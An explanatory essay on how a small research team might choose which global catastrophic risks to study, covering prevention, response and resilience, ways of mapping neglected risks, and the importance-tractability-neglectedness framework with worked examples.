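# Choosing which catastrophic risks to work on: neglected risks, averting catastrophes, and coping with them

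## The three options and how they relate

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of loss of life or well-being on a global scale. Examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics and asteroid strikes. Few people study such risks as a class, and each group can take on only a little of the work. A team of about five researchers, for example, might have the time and money for two or three projects. It could study a catastrophe that almost nobody else is studying, join the people trying to make a known catastrophe less likely, or work out how the world would get through a catastrophe that happens anyway.

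Focusing on neglected risks is a way to choose which risk to work on, while averting catastrophes and coping with them are choices about what stage to act at. A team can therefore combine the first with one of the others, and in practice it usually has to, although people often discuss the three as rivals.

### How large a catastrophe

"Global catastrophic risk" has no sharp lower limit. Many researchers put the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, which today would mean over 800 million people. The Black Death may have killed about that share of the people then alive. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3–6%, which is below that threshold. The U.S. Code (2022) gives no number and refers instead to events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

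An existential risk is worse. The standard definition comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines it as a risk of humanity's premature extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The second part covers a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, or a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. The U.S. Code uses the term only for extinction. The philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction can be a catastrophe only if it is premature.

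The choice between the two terms affects which projects look good. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war also prevents every later generation from existing. Most people think the opposite. A team that agrees with Parfit will put a very high value on anything that keeps the last 1% alive, such as a remote refuge with its own food. A team that mainly counts deaths among people now living will put little value on the refuge and much more on preventing the war. A team should therefore decide which term it is trying to reduce before it compares projects.

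### At what stage to act

Averting a catastrophe, also called prevention, means lowering the probability that it happens. Coping means lowering the harm once it has begun. A household averts a fire by replacing frayed wiring, and copes with one by keeping an extinguisher and having relatives with a spare room. On the global scale, pushing an asteroid off course would avert an impact, and storing enough food to last through the dark years afterward would help people cope with one.

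Averting a catastrophe means lowering the chance that it begins, while coping with one means reducing the damage that follows. Timing doesn't distinguish them, because coping can also require work done in advance. A fire extinguisher has to be on the landing before the fire starts, and food has to be stored before the asteroid lands.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides coping into response, which stops a catastrophe that has begun from growing to a global scale, and resilience, which is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. Prevention, response and resilience form three defence layers. A risk must get past each layer in turn to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of getting past each one.

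One of their scenarios shows how all three layers apply to a single risk. A faulty early-warning system reports an attack, a nuclear power launches what it believes is a counterstrike, and smoke from the burning cities blocks so much sunlight that harvests fail around the world. A more reliable warning system would prevent this war. Response would be a way for the two governments to stop after the first missiles, and resilience would be a way to feed people without normal harvests.

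Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the boundaries are not crisp. One reason is that a measure's label depends on which event is called the catastrophe. If a telephone line between two capitals keeps a border war from going nuclear, it averts a nuclear war but is also a response to the border war. It helps to name the event before sorting the measures. Some risks also leave no room for response in the everyday sense. The damage from a large asteroid is global almost from the moment it lands, so there is no smaller disaster to contain first. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count mitigation prepared in advance as part of the response layer.

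A general-purpose measure protects against many different risks, including some that nobody has identified yet. Stored food, for example, is as useful after a volcanic eruption as after a nuclear war. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care to avoid a harm because protection against its consequences exists. For example, a household with generous fire insurance may put off rewiring the house.

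"Response" and "resilience" have different meanings in disaster management than in the three-layer scheme. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017) defines response as action taken "directly before, during or immediately after a disaster" to save lives and meet basic needs. A plan drawn up ten years early would count as preparedness, which PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* describes as the knowledge and capacities that governments and communities develop to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. In the three-layer scheme, the same plan can belong to response.

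The definitions of "resilience" differ more. UNDRR defines it as the ability of any system, community or society to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from a hazard, so a town that rebuilds quickly after a flood is resilient. In the three-layer scheme, resilience applies only once a catastrophe is global. Writing on AI risk tends to follow the broader usage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts resilience measures into four groups (resist, absorb, recover, adapt), and the first includes making a shock less likely, which is averting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same list, and calls incident response and resilience necessary particularly where prevention is difficult. A team looking for gaps will greatly overestimate how many people are thinking about surviving a global catastrophe if it counts everyone who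 works on "resilience".

### Which risk to work on

An uncovered risk is a catastrophic risk, or a stage of one, that few or no competent people are working on. It is like a gas boiler that nobody has ever inspected, in the basement of a block of flats where every tenant tests the smoke alarm. The boiler may be perfectly safe, but it is worth inspecting because nobody knows.

Some risks are neglected because nobody has thought of them. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health. Similarly, *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that until about three decades ago people did not know that a huge volcanic eruption could wipe out humanity. The paper infers that other extinction risks probably remain to be discovered, which seems right, although that doesn't help us identify them.

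Other risks are well known but still attract little work. One reason, according to Bostrom, is that safety from existential risk is a public good. Nobody can keep others from enjoying it, so whoever pays for it, even a large country, gets only a small part of the benefit. Most of the people who would benefit are not born yet and cannot pay for it. Bostrom also expected new research money to go to lesser risks that an established discipline could study with its usual methods, rather than to subjects such as machine superintelligence, advanced molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and totalitarianism.

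The first item on that list is out of date. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* reports that the literature has turned towards AI over the last decade, and that the yearly number of studies on catastrophic risks rose from about 10 in 2010 to about 150 in 2023. A gap that existed when Bostrom wrote may have been filled since, so a team should not take its list of neglected risks from an old paper.

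Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of project:

| | Averting | Coping |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | Deflecting asteroids | Stockpiling vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment against an epidemic |
| **Uncovered** | Preventing disasters from advanced molecular nanotechnology | Growing food without sunlight |

The entries in the top row are fairly certain, since space agencies have flown missions to test asteroid deflection and medical stockpiles are an established precaution. The entries in the bottom row are a matter of judgement. Nanotechnology is there because of Bostrom's remark, which is more than a decade old, so a team would want to check it before acting on it. Only a few researchers work on food without sunlight, which is very little work for a problem that could decide whether billions of people eat. Their ideas include growing mushrooms on dead trees, turning plant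 fibre into sugar, and feeding natural gas to bacteria that people or animals could then eat.

Two of the cells can concern the same risk. For example, a large enough asteroid could throw up dust that stops crops from growing for years. Space agencies work on averting an impact, but hardly anyone works on coping with one, so a team that dismissed asteroids as "covered" would miss the neglected stage. This is why the definition of an uncovered risk includes a single stage of a risk as well as a whole risk.

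The table also shows what each of the three original options leaves open. A team that chooses uncovered risks has picked a row but must still pick a column, averting or coping. A team that chooses averting must still decide what to avert. A newly noticed risk also needs some work that belongs in neither column, because somebody has to find out whether the danger is real and how it would unfold. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists the aims of research on existential risk, placing the identification of risks and the mapping of their causes before devising strategies against them. An uncovered risk is likely to keep a small team on those first two tasks for some time.

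### What one more project adds

The decision relies on three ideas from economics. The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. The marginal value of work on the risk is the good that the next unit of work would do. This differs from the average value per unit because of diminishing returns: the first people to work on a risk make the easiest gains, and later people achieve less with the same effort.

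Suppose, using invented figures, that risk A has a 1% chance of killing 800 million people this century, an expected loss of 8 million lives. Risk B would kill as many but is a tenth as likely, so its expected loss is 800,000. If 2,000 people already work on A, another year of one researcher's time might cut its expected loss by 20 lives. If only five people work on B, an extra year there might cut its expected loss by 200, so the team would do ten times as much good by working on B, even though it is the smaller risk.

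The team uses the number of people already at work as a proxy for marginal value, or how much good additional work would do. Neglectedness, meaning how few resources go to a problem, suggests high marginal value but doesn't guarantee it. Perhaps only five people work on B because the other experts looked and found nothing useful to do.

The same reasoning applies to choosing among defence layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that once people have made the cheap improvements to one layer, spending on the next does as much good, so a large enough budget should be spread across all three. They add that a smaller budget may run out before that point. Five researchers are a very small resource, but the best layer for them to work on depends on how much everyone else has already spent on each.

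### From research to protection

A research team can produce estimates, designs and policy proposals, but it does not deflect asteroids or fill granaries itself. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* summarises six risks, from AI to supervolcanoes, and gives the likelihood and consequences of each where feasible. The Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT* describes a new Swedish centre for the study of emerging technologies, which plans to publish forecasts and policy scenarios and build prototypes that outside partners can test. Researchers also occasionally create a whole field, such as the study of existential risk, which Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* dates to the last two decades.

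All of this protects people only when somebody else acts on it, and asteroid deflection shows how long that can take. Astronomers built automated surveys to find dangerous asteroids, then realised that finding one was of little use without a way to deal with it. According to ESA's *Hera team congratulates NASA asteroid impactors* (2022), the mathematician Andrea Milani outlined a test in 2002 in which one spacecraft would hit an asteroid while a second measured how far it moved. NASA's DART spacecraft carried out the first half on 26 September 2022, four years after Milani died, by striking Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid.

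The collision worked, shortening Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). The second half of Milani's plan is only now under way. Hera, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft, has reached Dimorphos, and the agency released its first close-up images on 25 November 2026. Hera will spend some months measuring the crater and the asteroid's mass, which engineers need in order to predict how a different asteroid would react. Germany paid about 130 million euros for Hera, roughly 37% of the funding, which puts the total near 350 million. Turning one researcher's outline into a tested method therefore took twenty years, two space agencies and more money than any research team has. There is still no deflection spacecraft standing ready. Stahl (2026), in *Hera's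 first close-up images of Didymos and Dimorphos*, says only that the results could help to defend the Earth in future.

Asteroids are an easy case in one respect, because one rich country can act alone. Many other measures need governments to cooperate, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that a sound policy may not be adopted because each government would rather let the others bear the cost. It helps when someone has a duty to read the research. U.S. law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to Congress at least every ten years, so a team that estimates these risks has one reader it can plan for.

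A team can track whether others use its work. The Institute for Futures Studies intends to follow media coverage, citations in legislation and white papers, academic citations, and the adoption of its software and guidelines. But a team could score well on all of these measures without making anyone safer, and a fall in the risk itself is much harder to observe, especially for a catastrophe that has never happened.

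## Finding out which risks are uncovered

A team can look for uncovered risks by drawing up a grid with a row for each risk and columns for prevention, response and resilience. In each cell, the team records how many papers exist, how many people are working in that area and how much money they have, to see where nobody is working.

Existing lists of risks can supply the rows. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of such lists by a researcher in the field, cites a review by Sepasspour (2023) of 31 books and 7 reports on global catastrophic risk. Eight risks came up most often: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Tähtinen and colleagues (2024) used 1,714 documents and 54 interviews to compile a longer list of 153 possible crises, but these include stock market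 crashes and the loss of broadband, which would be unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. A small team will probably do better to start with the eight and add to them.

### A sample grid

Most of the money figures in the grid below come from Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, written in 2014 for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. They are too old to rely on, so a team would have to replace them. The entries on papers come from *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), which counted and sorted the field's publications. A dash means that the team still has to fill in the cell, not that nobody works in that area.

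| Risk | Whole risk | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | About a quarter of the field's documents each year; under $10 million a year from foundations (2014) | – | – | – |
| Climate change | Nearly as many documents as AI; hundreds of millions of dollars a year from U.S. foundations (2014) | – | Research on solar geoengineering: about $10 million a year worldwide (2014) | – |
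| Nuclear war | No group of documents of its own; tens of millions of dollars a year from foundations (2014) | – | – | Emergency food research: a group of documents since 2015, with few authors |
| Pandemics | A group of documents of its own; about $5 billion from the U.S. government (2012) | – | – | – |
| Asteroids | Hardly any documents that use the field's terms | NASA had found 93% of the asteroids big enough for a possible global catastrophe (2014); Hera cost about €350 million | – | The same emergency food research |

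The climate row shows why each stage needs its own cell, because a large total for a risk can hide a stage that gets little money. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, and Berger saw it as a possible fast response if warming turned out much worse than expected. Research on it received about $10 million a year, mostly from governments, while American foundations were spending hundreds of millions on climate change.

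How neglected a risk looks also depends on whose money the team counts. Biosecurity, which covers natural pandemics as well as biological weapons and accidents, received about $5 billion from the U.S. government in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation then active in it, at a fairly low level. Berger thought the distinction between government and foundation money could matter because a foundation might influence how a government spends a much larger sum. It matters to a research team because government money often pays for laboratories and stockpiles, and a large budget for those is weak evidence that many people are studying the worst cases.

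Emergency food research appears in two rows and would appear in a third if the grid included supervolcanoes, since all three catastrophes can block sunlight. A team should count each food researcher only once, because adding up the rows would count the same people twice, or three times with supervolcanoes included.

In 2014, a colleague of Berger's noted that there did not seem to be any well-resourced, full-time efforts to prepare for major developments in AI. AI is now the largest topic in the literature on global catastrophic risk.

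The grid doesn't include head counts, which take more work to get than the other two figures. A team can get a rough count by adding up the different authors who have published on a risk in the last few years, then writing to a few of them to ask who else works on it. The team should also ask how secure the work is, because a cell that depends on one small group could be empty a year later. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), one of the few organisations that study these risks as a class, describes itself as small in its *2024 Annual Report*, and considered disbanding.

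### What the field writes about

Jehn and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt so far to fill in the "papers" part of the grid in their review. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437.

They then grouped the documents by their reference lists, because two papers that cite the same works probably belong to the same discussion. Each work that both papers cite adds 1/*n* to the strength of the link between them, where *n* is the number of documents in the collection that cite it, so rarely cited works count for more. A book cited by 200 documents adds only 1/200, while a source that no other document cites adds 1/2. A computer program used these links to sort the documents into clusters.

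About half of the documents had no references in common with the main body and dropped out at this stage, although the researchers looked through them by hand for anything important. They also discarded very small clusters and weakly linked documents. Next they read titles and abstracts and removed eight clusters that a majority of them judged irrelevant, for example because "existential risk" there referred to a patient's illness. Three more small clusters went later. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

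- foundations (definitions, ethics and methods)
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism (the use of science to overcome the limits of the human body and mind)
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies

Only some of these clusters match a row of the grid, and only the food cluster nearly matches a single column, so a team that wants paper counts by stage will have to sort the documents itself. Transhumanism isn't a risk, but it forms a cluster partly because several early researchers on existential risk had ties to the movement.

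The review confirms the growth in yearly output described earlier, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These totals still include some false positives and papers that mention catastrophic risk only in passing, but a separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend. Governance and foundational work made up a larger share of the literature before 2010 than afterward. The food cluster began in 2015, and its papers mostly build on two from that year, one comparing emergency foods by cost-effectiveness and the other mapping ways to make the food system more resilient.

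The field's output fell in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. The pandemics cluster grew that year, while every other cluster shrank or stayed flat. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers turned from other risks to COVID-19, some of them perhaps leaving academic work to do so. If they are right, the field has little spare capacity, and a crisis involving one risk can leave gaps in research on the others. A team that filled in its grid from 2020 papers would have found gaps that were partly temporary.

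The number of papers on a risk is also a poor guide to how many people work on it. A small group wrote most of the papers in the food cluster, and it includes many of the field's most prolific authors. Losing one of them could therefore do more damage than losing someone from the AI cluster, where authorship is spread more widely. About 60% of the publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom, and roughly three quarters of the authors are men, judging by first names. The review recommends changing both, arguing in part that people with different perspectives tend to reach sounder conclusions.

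The most useful findings for a team looking for gaps are the missing topics. Nuclear war has no cluster, although scientists have studied it for about as long as climate change. Research on asteroids and ecological collapse is also largely missing, and Jehn and colleagues found no document directly about war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk.

### What a search by label misses

Researchers do study nuclear war, but the search missed most of their work because it doesn't use either of the field's own two terms. Research on nuclear war began in 1945, more than half a century before anyone used "existential risk" in its present sense. Climate scientists have simulated the cooling that would follow a nuclear war, and others have used those simulations to estimate the effect on food supplies.

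Jehn and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give an example from their own work. The search missed their study on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war because the study uses neither term. Research on several major grain regions failing at once is missing for similar reasons. Such searches also miss much of the technical work on AI because people publish it on internet forums, so even the largest cluster may be undercounted.

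The team can fix this with fairly little work. For each row that looks empty, it can run a second search using the terms specialists in the hazard use, such as "nuclear winter" or "crop failure", and then read a sample of the results to see whether anyone follows the damage through to the worst case. This test would probably take asteroids off the list of gaps, at least for prevention. According to the review, researchers in the field write little about asteroids because a large impact is unlikely soon and because its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter, which other papers cover.

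The lack of research on ecological collapse is harder to explain. Jehn and colleagues call it surprisingly under-researched as a catastrophic risk, given how much ecologists write about it and how much is at stake, though they think the explanation may again be a large community outside the field. If so, the gap might be between ecologists, who know how a fishery collapses, and risk researchers, who ask how many people would go hungry. A small team could work on connecting the two without collecting its own ecological data.

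### Looking for risks that are not on the list

Counting papers can only show gaps among risks that somebody has already listed. Researchers use several methods to find unlisted risks, and they tend to find a different sort with each.

In a horizon scan, a panel of experts collects possible future problems and votes on which deserve attention. Dal Prá and colleagues (2024) ran one for global catastrophic risks with 32 scientists. According to *What could go wrong?*, whose author sat on the panel, the members submitted 96 issues they thought were "flying under the radar", then cut the list to the 15 that most of them considered important. These include the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems, a chain of satellite collisions that makes low orbit unusable, the destruction of a major trade hub, and a weakening of the ocean's ability to absorb carbon dioxide.

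Many of the 15 are new routes to familiar catastrophes. AI in a nuclear command system matters because it could start a nuclear war, and declining trust in governments matters because it would make almost any disaster harder to manage. Such entries are still useful because they point to a neglected part of a well-known risk. But in a vote, a danger that only one specialist understands is likely to lose to one that everybody has read about, even though a team looking for uncovered risks most wants to hear about the specialist's. If the organisers will share them, the 81 issues that the panel dropped may be worth an afternoon's reading.

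*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) offers a more systematic method. It breaks every scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate it. With an asteroid, for example, the food system fails because dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and people lack the means to deflect the asteroid.

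"Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" sorts critical systems into seven groups, from physical systems through cells, bodies and ecosystems to technological society. Harm can spread naturally on a global scale, through human-built networks, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses. Prevention can fail at the level of individuals, between individuals, within institutions or beyond any one institution. Choosing one group from each set gives 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations, and a team can check whether any real risk fits each one.

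Most combinations will yield nothing, but some suggest scenarios that rarely appear on lists. Combining ecosystems with things that copy themselves might lead a team to consider a disease that infects many species of fish. Avin and colleagues mention such a virus, and note that ocean currents could carry it much faster than it would spread alone. The combination gives researchers a question to look into, but doesn't show that the disease is likely or that it would kill many people. The method can also rearrange only the systems and mechanisms that its users have thought of, and Avin and colleagues accept that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises.

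Specifying how prevention failed can split one row into several. A pandemic that begins because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases needs different work from one that begins with a laboratory accident. Many people may be working on one and hardly anyone on the other.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, object to beginning with dramatic events at all. They borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

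Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard, a badly built house is a vulnerability, and the number of such houses near the fault is the exposure. Because the formula multiplies the three, a moderate hazard can be as dangerous as a severe one if society is vulnerable enough. The factors have no agreed units, so the formula is a way of thinking about risk rather than a calculation.

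Liu and colleagues further divide vulnerabilities by origin. Some come from human nature or from humanity's place in the universe, such as living on only one planet. Others exist because nobody has acted, because people acted badly, or because somebody created them on purpose. Having no plan for feeding the world after a failed harvest is an example of inaction. Governments choose to be vulnerable when they base their security on being able to destroy one another.

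This approach is good at finding the slow, unspectacular dangers that the paper's title refers to, such as a loss of trust so severe that countries can no longer cooperate against any threat. Its drawback is that almost any social problem can qualify. A team using it needs to write down each step from the problem to deaths on a global scale, and drop the case if it can't.

Research on systemic risk studies how connections between systems turn a small shock into a large one. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, ran aground in the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Connections usually help with small shocks, because a country with a poor harvest can buy grain from a country with a good one. But they can also spread a larger shock. When food prices jump, for example, some governments restrict exports, which usually pushes prices up further.

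Volcanoes show what this can add to a grid. The only eruptions on the usual lists are those of supervolcanoes. Mani and colleagues (2021), in a study from the food cluster of the bibliometric review, argue that much smaller eruptions could also have catastrophic effects, because some volcanoes are close to infrastructure that the whole world uses. A search by size of hazard would have missed this risk, which may be the more pressing one because smaller eruptions are more frequent.

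Systemic work also identifies latent risks, which people create now but which become active only under later conditions. Suppose the world comes to rely on particles in the upper atmosphere to keep it cool, and a war then stops the flights that replenish them. Temperatures would rise quickly when governments were least able to cope. This danger falls in two rows, geoengineering and war, so researchers who each study only one row could easily miss it.

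### What governments leave out

National risk assessments can help fill in the grid because they show which dangers a government officially considers. In August 2025, for example, New Zealand's government published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) praises the briefing for planning ahead and for recognising that disasters can be catastrophic. But the briefing deals mainly with familiar natural hazards, along with some biological and technological threats, and leaves out most global catastrophic risks. Boyd and Wilson find the omission of war, including nuclear war, most striking.

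Boyd and Wilson's own research suggests that the omission matters, even though New Zealand is a long way from any likely target. They found that the main danger to the country from a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere would be a long breakdown in trade, which would cut off fuel for farm machinery and other industrial supplies, together with a nuclear winter that reduced harvests. A list of hazards that might strike New Zealand itself will not include these effects of a distant war.

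Boyd and Wilson campaign for governments to take such risks more seriously, and they were criticising a draft, but the same pattern appears in other documents. *What could go wrong?* compares assessments from five countries, all of which cover climate change and pandemics. Switzerland also covers AI, asteroids, solar storms and supervolcanoes. The United Kingdom covers most of the major risks but not asteroids, while the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand cover fewer.

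Whether a risk seems covered depends a lot on where a team looks, as nuclear war shows. In an earlier study, Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of explicit mentions of threats to human existence, while supervolcanoes and AI hardly appeared. But the UN's new catalogue of hazards for disaster planners omits nuclear war, though it includes asteroids and large eruptions. Diplomats do discuss how to prevent nuclear war, so the omission points to a gap in coping with it rather than averting it. A team would find that gap only by assessing averting and coping separately.

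The way officials assess risks hides other gaps. Boyd and Wilson complain that national assessments seldom explain what period they cover or how heavily they discount future harm. An assessment that covers the next five years will give little weight to an eruption expected once in several centuries, however many people it would kill.

### Why gaps persist

These risks are neglected partly because safety is a public good, as Bostrom points out, and no group has a strong reason to lobby for protection. Residents of a town that floods every few years will press their council for a wall, but protection from a volcanic winter helps eight billion people a little and has no lobby. Berger notes that future generations also cannot hold anyone to account today. Insurers and wealthy governments, which normally guard against disasters, also tend to ignore events they consider very improbable.

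Elections make this worse, because a government pays for preparations in its own term, while the disaster may come under a successor or not at all. Boyd and Wilson argue that short political cycles systematically undermine long-term planning, and want independent bodies, such as a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, to counteract them. They also cite a 2023 UN review, which found that governments still prioritized response over prevention eight years after agreeing on a plan to change that. Officials who see a danger may keep quiet for fear of alarming the public.

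Some of the reasons people neglect these risks are psychological. Wiener (2016), as summarised by Jehn and colleagues, points out that people find it hard to worry about something they have never experienced, and that the death of one named person often moves them more than the deaths of millions. Wiener adds that the threat of punishment does little to deter people from causing a catastrophe that would also destroy the courts.

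Some gaps come from how institutions divide their work. Most government agencies deal with a particular hazard, so when a danger spans the work of several agencies, none of them may be responsible for it. Boyd and Wilson think officials often overlook global catastrophic risks because many of these risks come from human activity and do not fit neatly into New Zealand's arrangements for civil defence and natural hazards.

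Jehn and colleagues trace the concentration on AI in existential risk research to the field's early years, when much of the work featured AI prominently. They think more work on other subjects would be fruitful, though they don't want less research on AI. Few organisations might do this work, and they don't always last. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, one of the field's main centres, has closed. GCRI has decided to carry on, and argues that somebody independent needs to look across all the risks, because work on one in isolation can make another worse.

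## Judging whether an uncovered risk deserves work

A gap in the grid may be there for a good reason, so a team needs a way to judge whether it deserves work. Many funders compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do, and for a catastrophic risk the expected loss is a reasonable measure. Tractability is how much progress extra work would make on the problem.

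The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, defines the three factors so that they multiply together:

- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

The middle terms cancel, leaving the marginal value, or the good done per extra person or dollar. Neglectedness here is one divided by the resources already in place. Adding one researcher to a group of ten expands it by 10%, but adding one to a group of a thousand expands it by only 0.1%.

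A simple model leads to the same formula. Suppose progress grows with the logarithm of the resources R that people have put in, so that each doubling of R solves the same additional share of the problem. The total value of the work is then importance × tractability × ln R, and the slope of that curve is:

marginal value = importance × tractability / R

Suppose, using invented figures, that risk A has an expected loss of 100 and funding of 100, while risk B has an expected loss of 4 and funding of 1. If they are equally tractable, A scores 100/100 = 1 and B scores 4/1 = 4, so the next unit of money does four times as much good on B, although A is 25 times as large. But if B is only a fifth as tractable, its score falls to 0.8, below A's. B's score also falls to 0.8 if the team has overlooked some of the work on B and its true funding is 5. Mistakes of that size are easy to make about a subject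 that hardly anyone has studied.

### Why progress might follow a logarithm

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt gave a reason for the logarithm. He assumes that people solve a problem once their total effort reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. The simplest way to express that ignorance is to spread the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, from the least effort that might be enough (x) to the most that might be necessary (y). The chance of success once total effort reaches z is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

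Suppose a problem might take anything from 1 to 1,000 researcher-years to solve. Increasing the total work from 1 to 10 researcher-years gives a one-in-three chance of solving it, and so does increasing it from 100 to 1,000. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, but the first doubling takes one additional researcher-year and the last takes 500.

In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the idea from single problems to whole fields. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher noticed a similar pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt treats the "law" of logarithmic returns as a rough approximation and accepts that other factors may also have slowed drug approvals.

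The approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted the first-rate contributors to various fields and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones. This matters because an uncovered risk is nearly always a new field. If returns on both risks in the example followed a square root, marginal value would be inversely proportional to the square root of funding. A would score 100/10 = 10 and B 4/1 = 4, so A would be the better choice. Counting prominent researchers is a crude way to measure progress, but the result is a reason to distrust a narrow win for a new subject.

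The logarithm also limits how much tractability can matter. In Cotton-Barratt's version of the formula, tractability is p / ln(y/z), where p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending rises from z to y. If p is one half, tractability is about 0.22 when y is ten times z, and about 0.04 when y is a million times z. Misjudging the required spending by a factor of 100,000 therefore changes tractability only sixfold. Exceptions include problems where p is almost zero however much people spend, such as building a perpetual motion machine or sending people to other stars soon.

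Cotton-Barratt uses nuclear fusion as an example, with rough figures of $5 billion a year in spending, $1,000 billion a year in benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The marginal value is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), where 4.6 is the natural log of 100, or about $22 for each extra dollar. A team can use the same calculation to make a first guess about an uncovered risk in an hour.

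### Whether neglect is a good sign

People may ignore a risk because it is tiny or because nothing can be done about it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with limited resources), uses a simple model in which all other funders share the values of a team choosing what to work on and know as much as it does. These funders would move money from problems where it does less good to problems where it does more, until an extra dollar did equal good on every problem they funded. Among those problems, the amount of funding would be unrelated to marginal value, and the problems with no funding would be the worst ones to work on.

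Real funders are only partly like this, so neglect is still a reason to work on a risk, but a weaker one than the formula implies. The post recommends looking for problems that others neglect because their values differ. If governments ignore volcanic winter because one is unlikely before the next election, their neglect isn't evidence that the work is useless. Neglect is more worrying when other researchers on catastrophic risk, who mostly share the team's aims, have considered a subject and left it alone. The team should write to two or three of them and ask why.

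People neglect some problems, such as ageing, partly because they look hopeless. 80,000 Hours notes that ageing plays a part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Relevant work can also go by another name. Most progress on ageing has probably come from general biomedical research, which a count of "anti-ageing" institutes would miss.

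80,000 Hours counts only direct work and gives a lower tractability score if others have already tried many of the promising ideas under another label. Unless it has searched thoroughly, it assumes that somebody is spending at least $1 million a year on any problem. This assumption helps with an objection in *Against neglectedness*, another forum post, that the formula requires dividing by zero when a problem has no resources.

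A risk can also look neglected only because a team has defined it too narrowly. Hardly anyone may be studying eruptions that would close one particular strait, but those eruptions account for only a small part of the expected loss from volcanoes. The importance score and the funding figure have to cover the same set of events.

Other critics doubt that returns diminish at all. Feng argues that they usually follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then fast, and gives solar power as an example. *Neglectedness is overrated* makes a similar case for political campaigns, where each new supporter can make it easier to attract the next. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius makes the version of the argument most relevant to a research team, after looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody was working on either, which at first seemed an advantage,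 but a newcomer has no earlier work to build on and has to do the groundwork. Five researchers could easily spend their first year learning what to read.

*Against neglectedness* adds that some work is worth almost nothing until the last piece is in place, as with a vaccine that is 90% finished and protects nobody. Cotton-Barratt's model already allows for this, since it assigns no value to partial solutions. Returns still diminish on average because nobody knows in advance where the threshold lies. If people do know what remains to be done and what it will cost, as with filling a warehouse, the logarithm is the wrong model.

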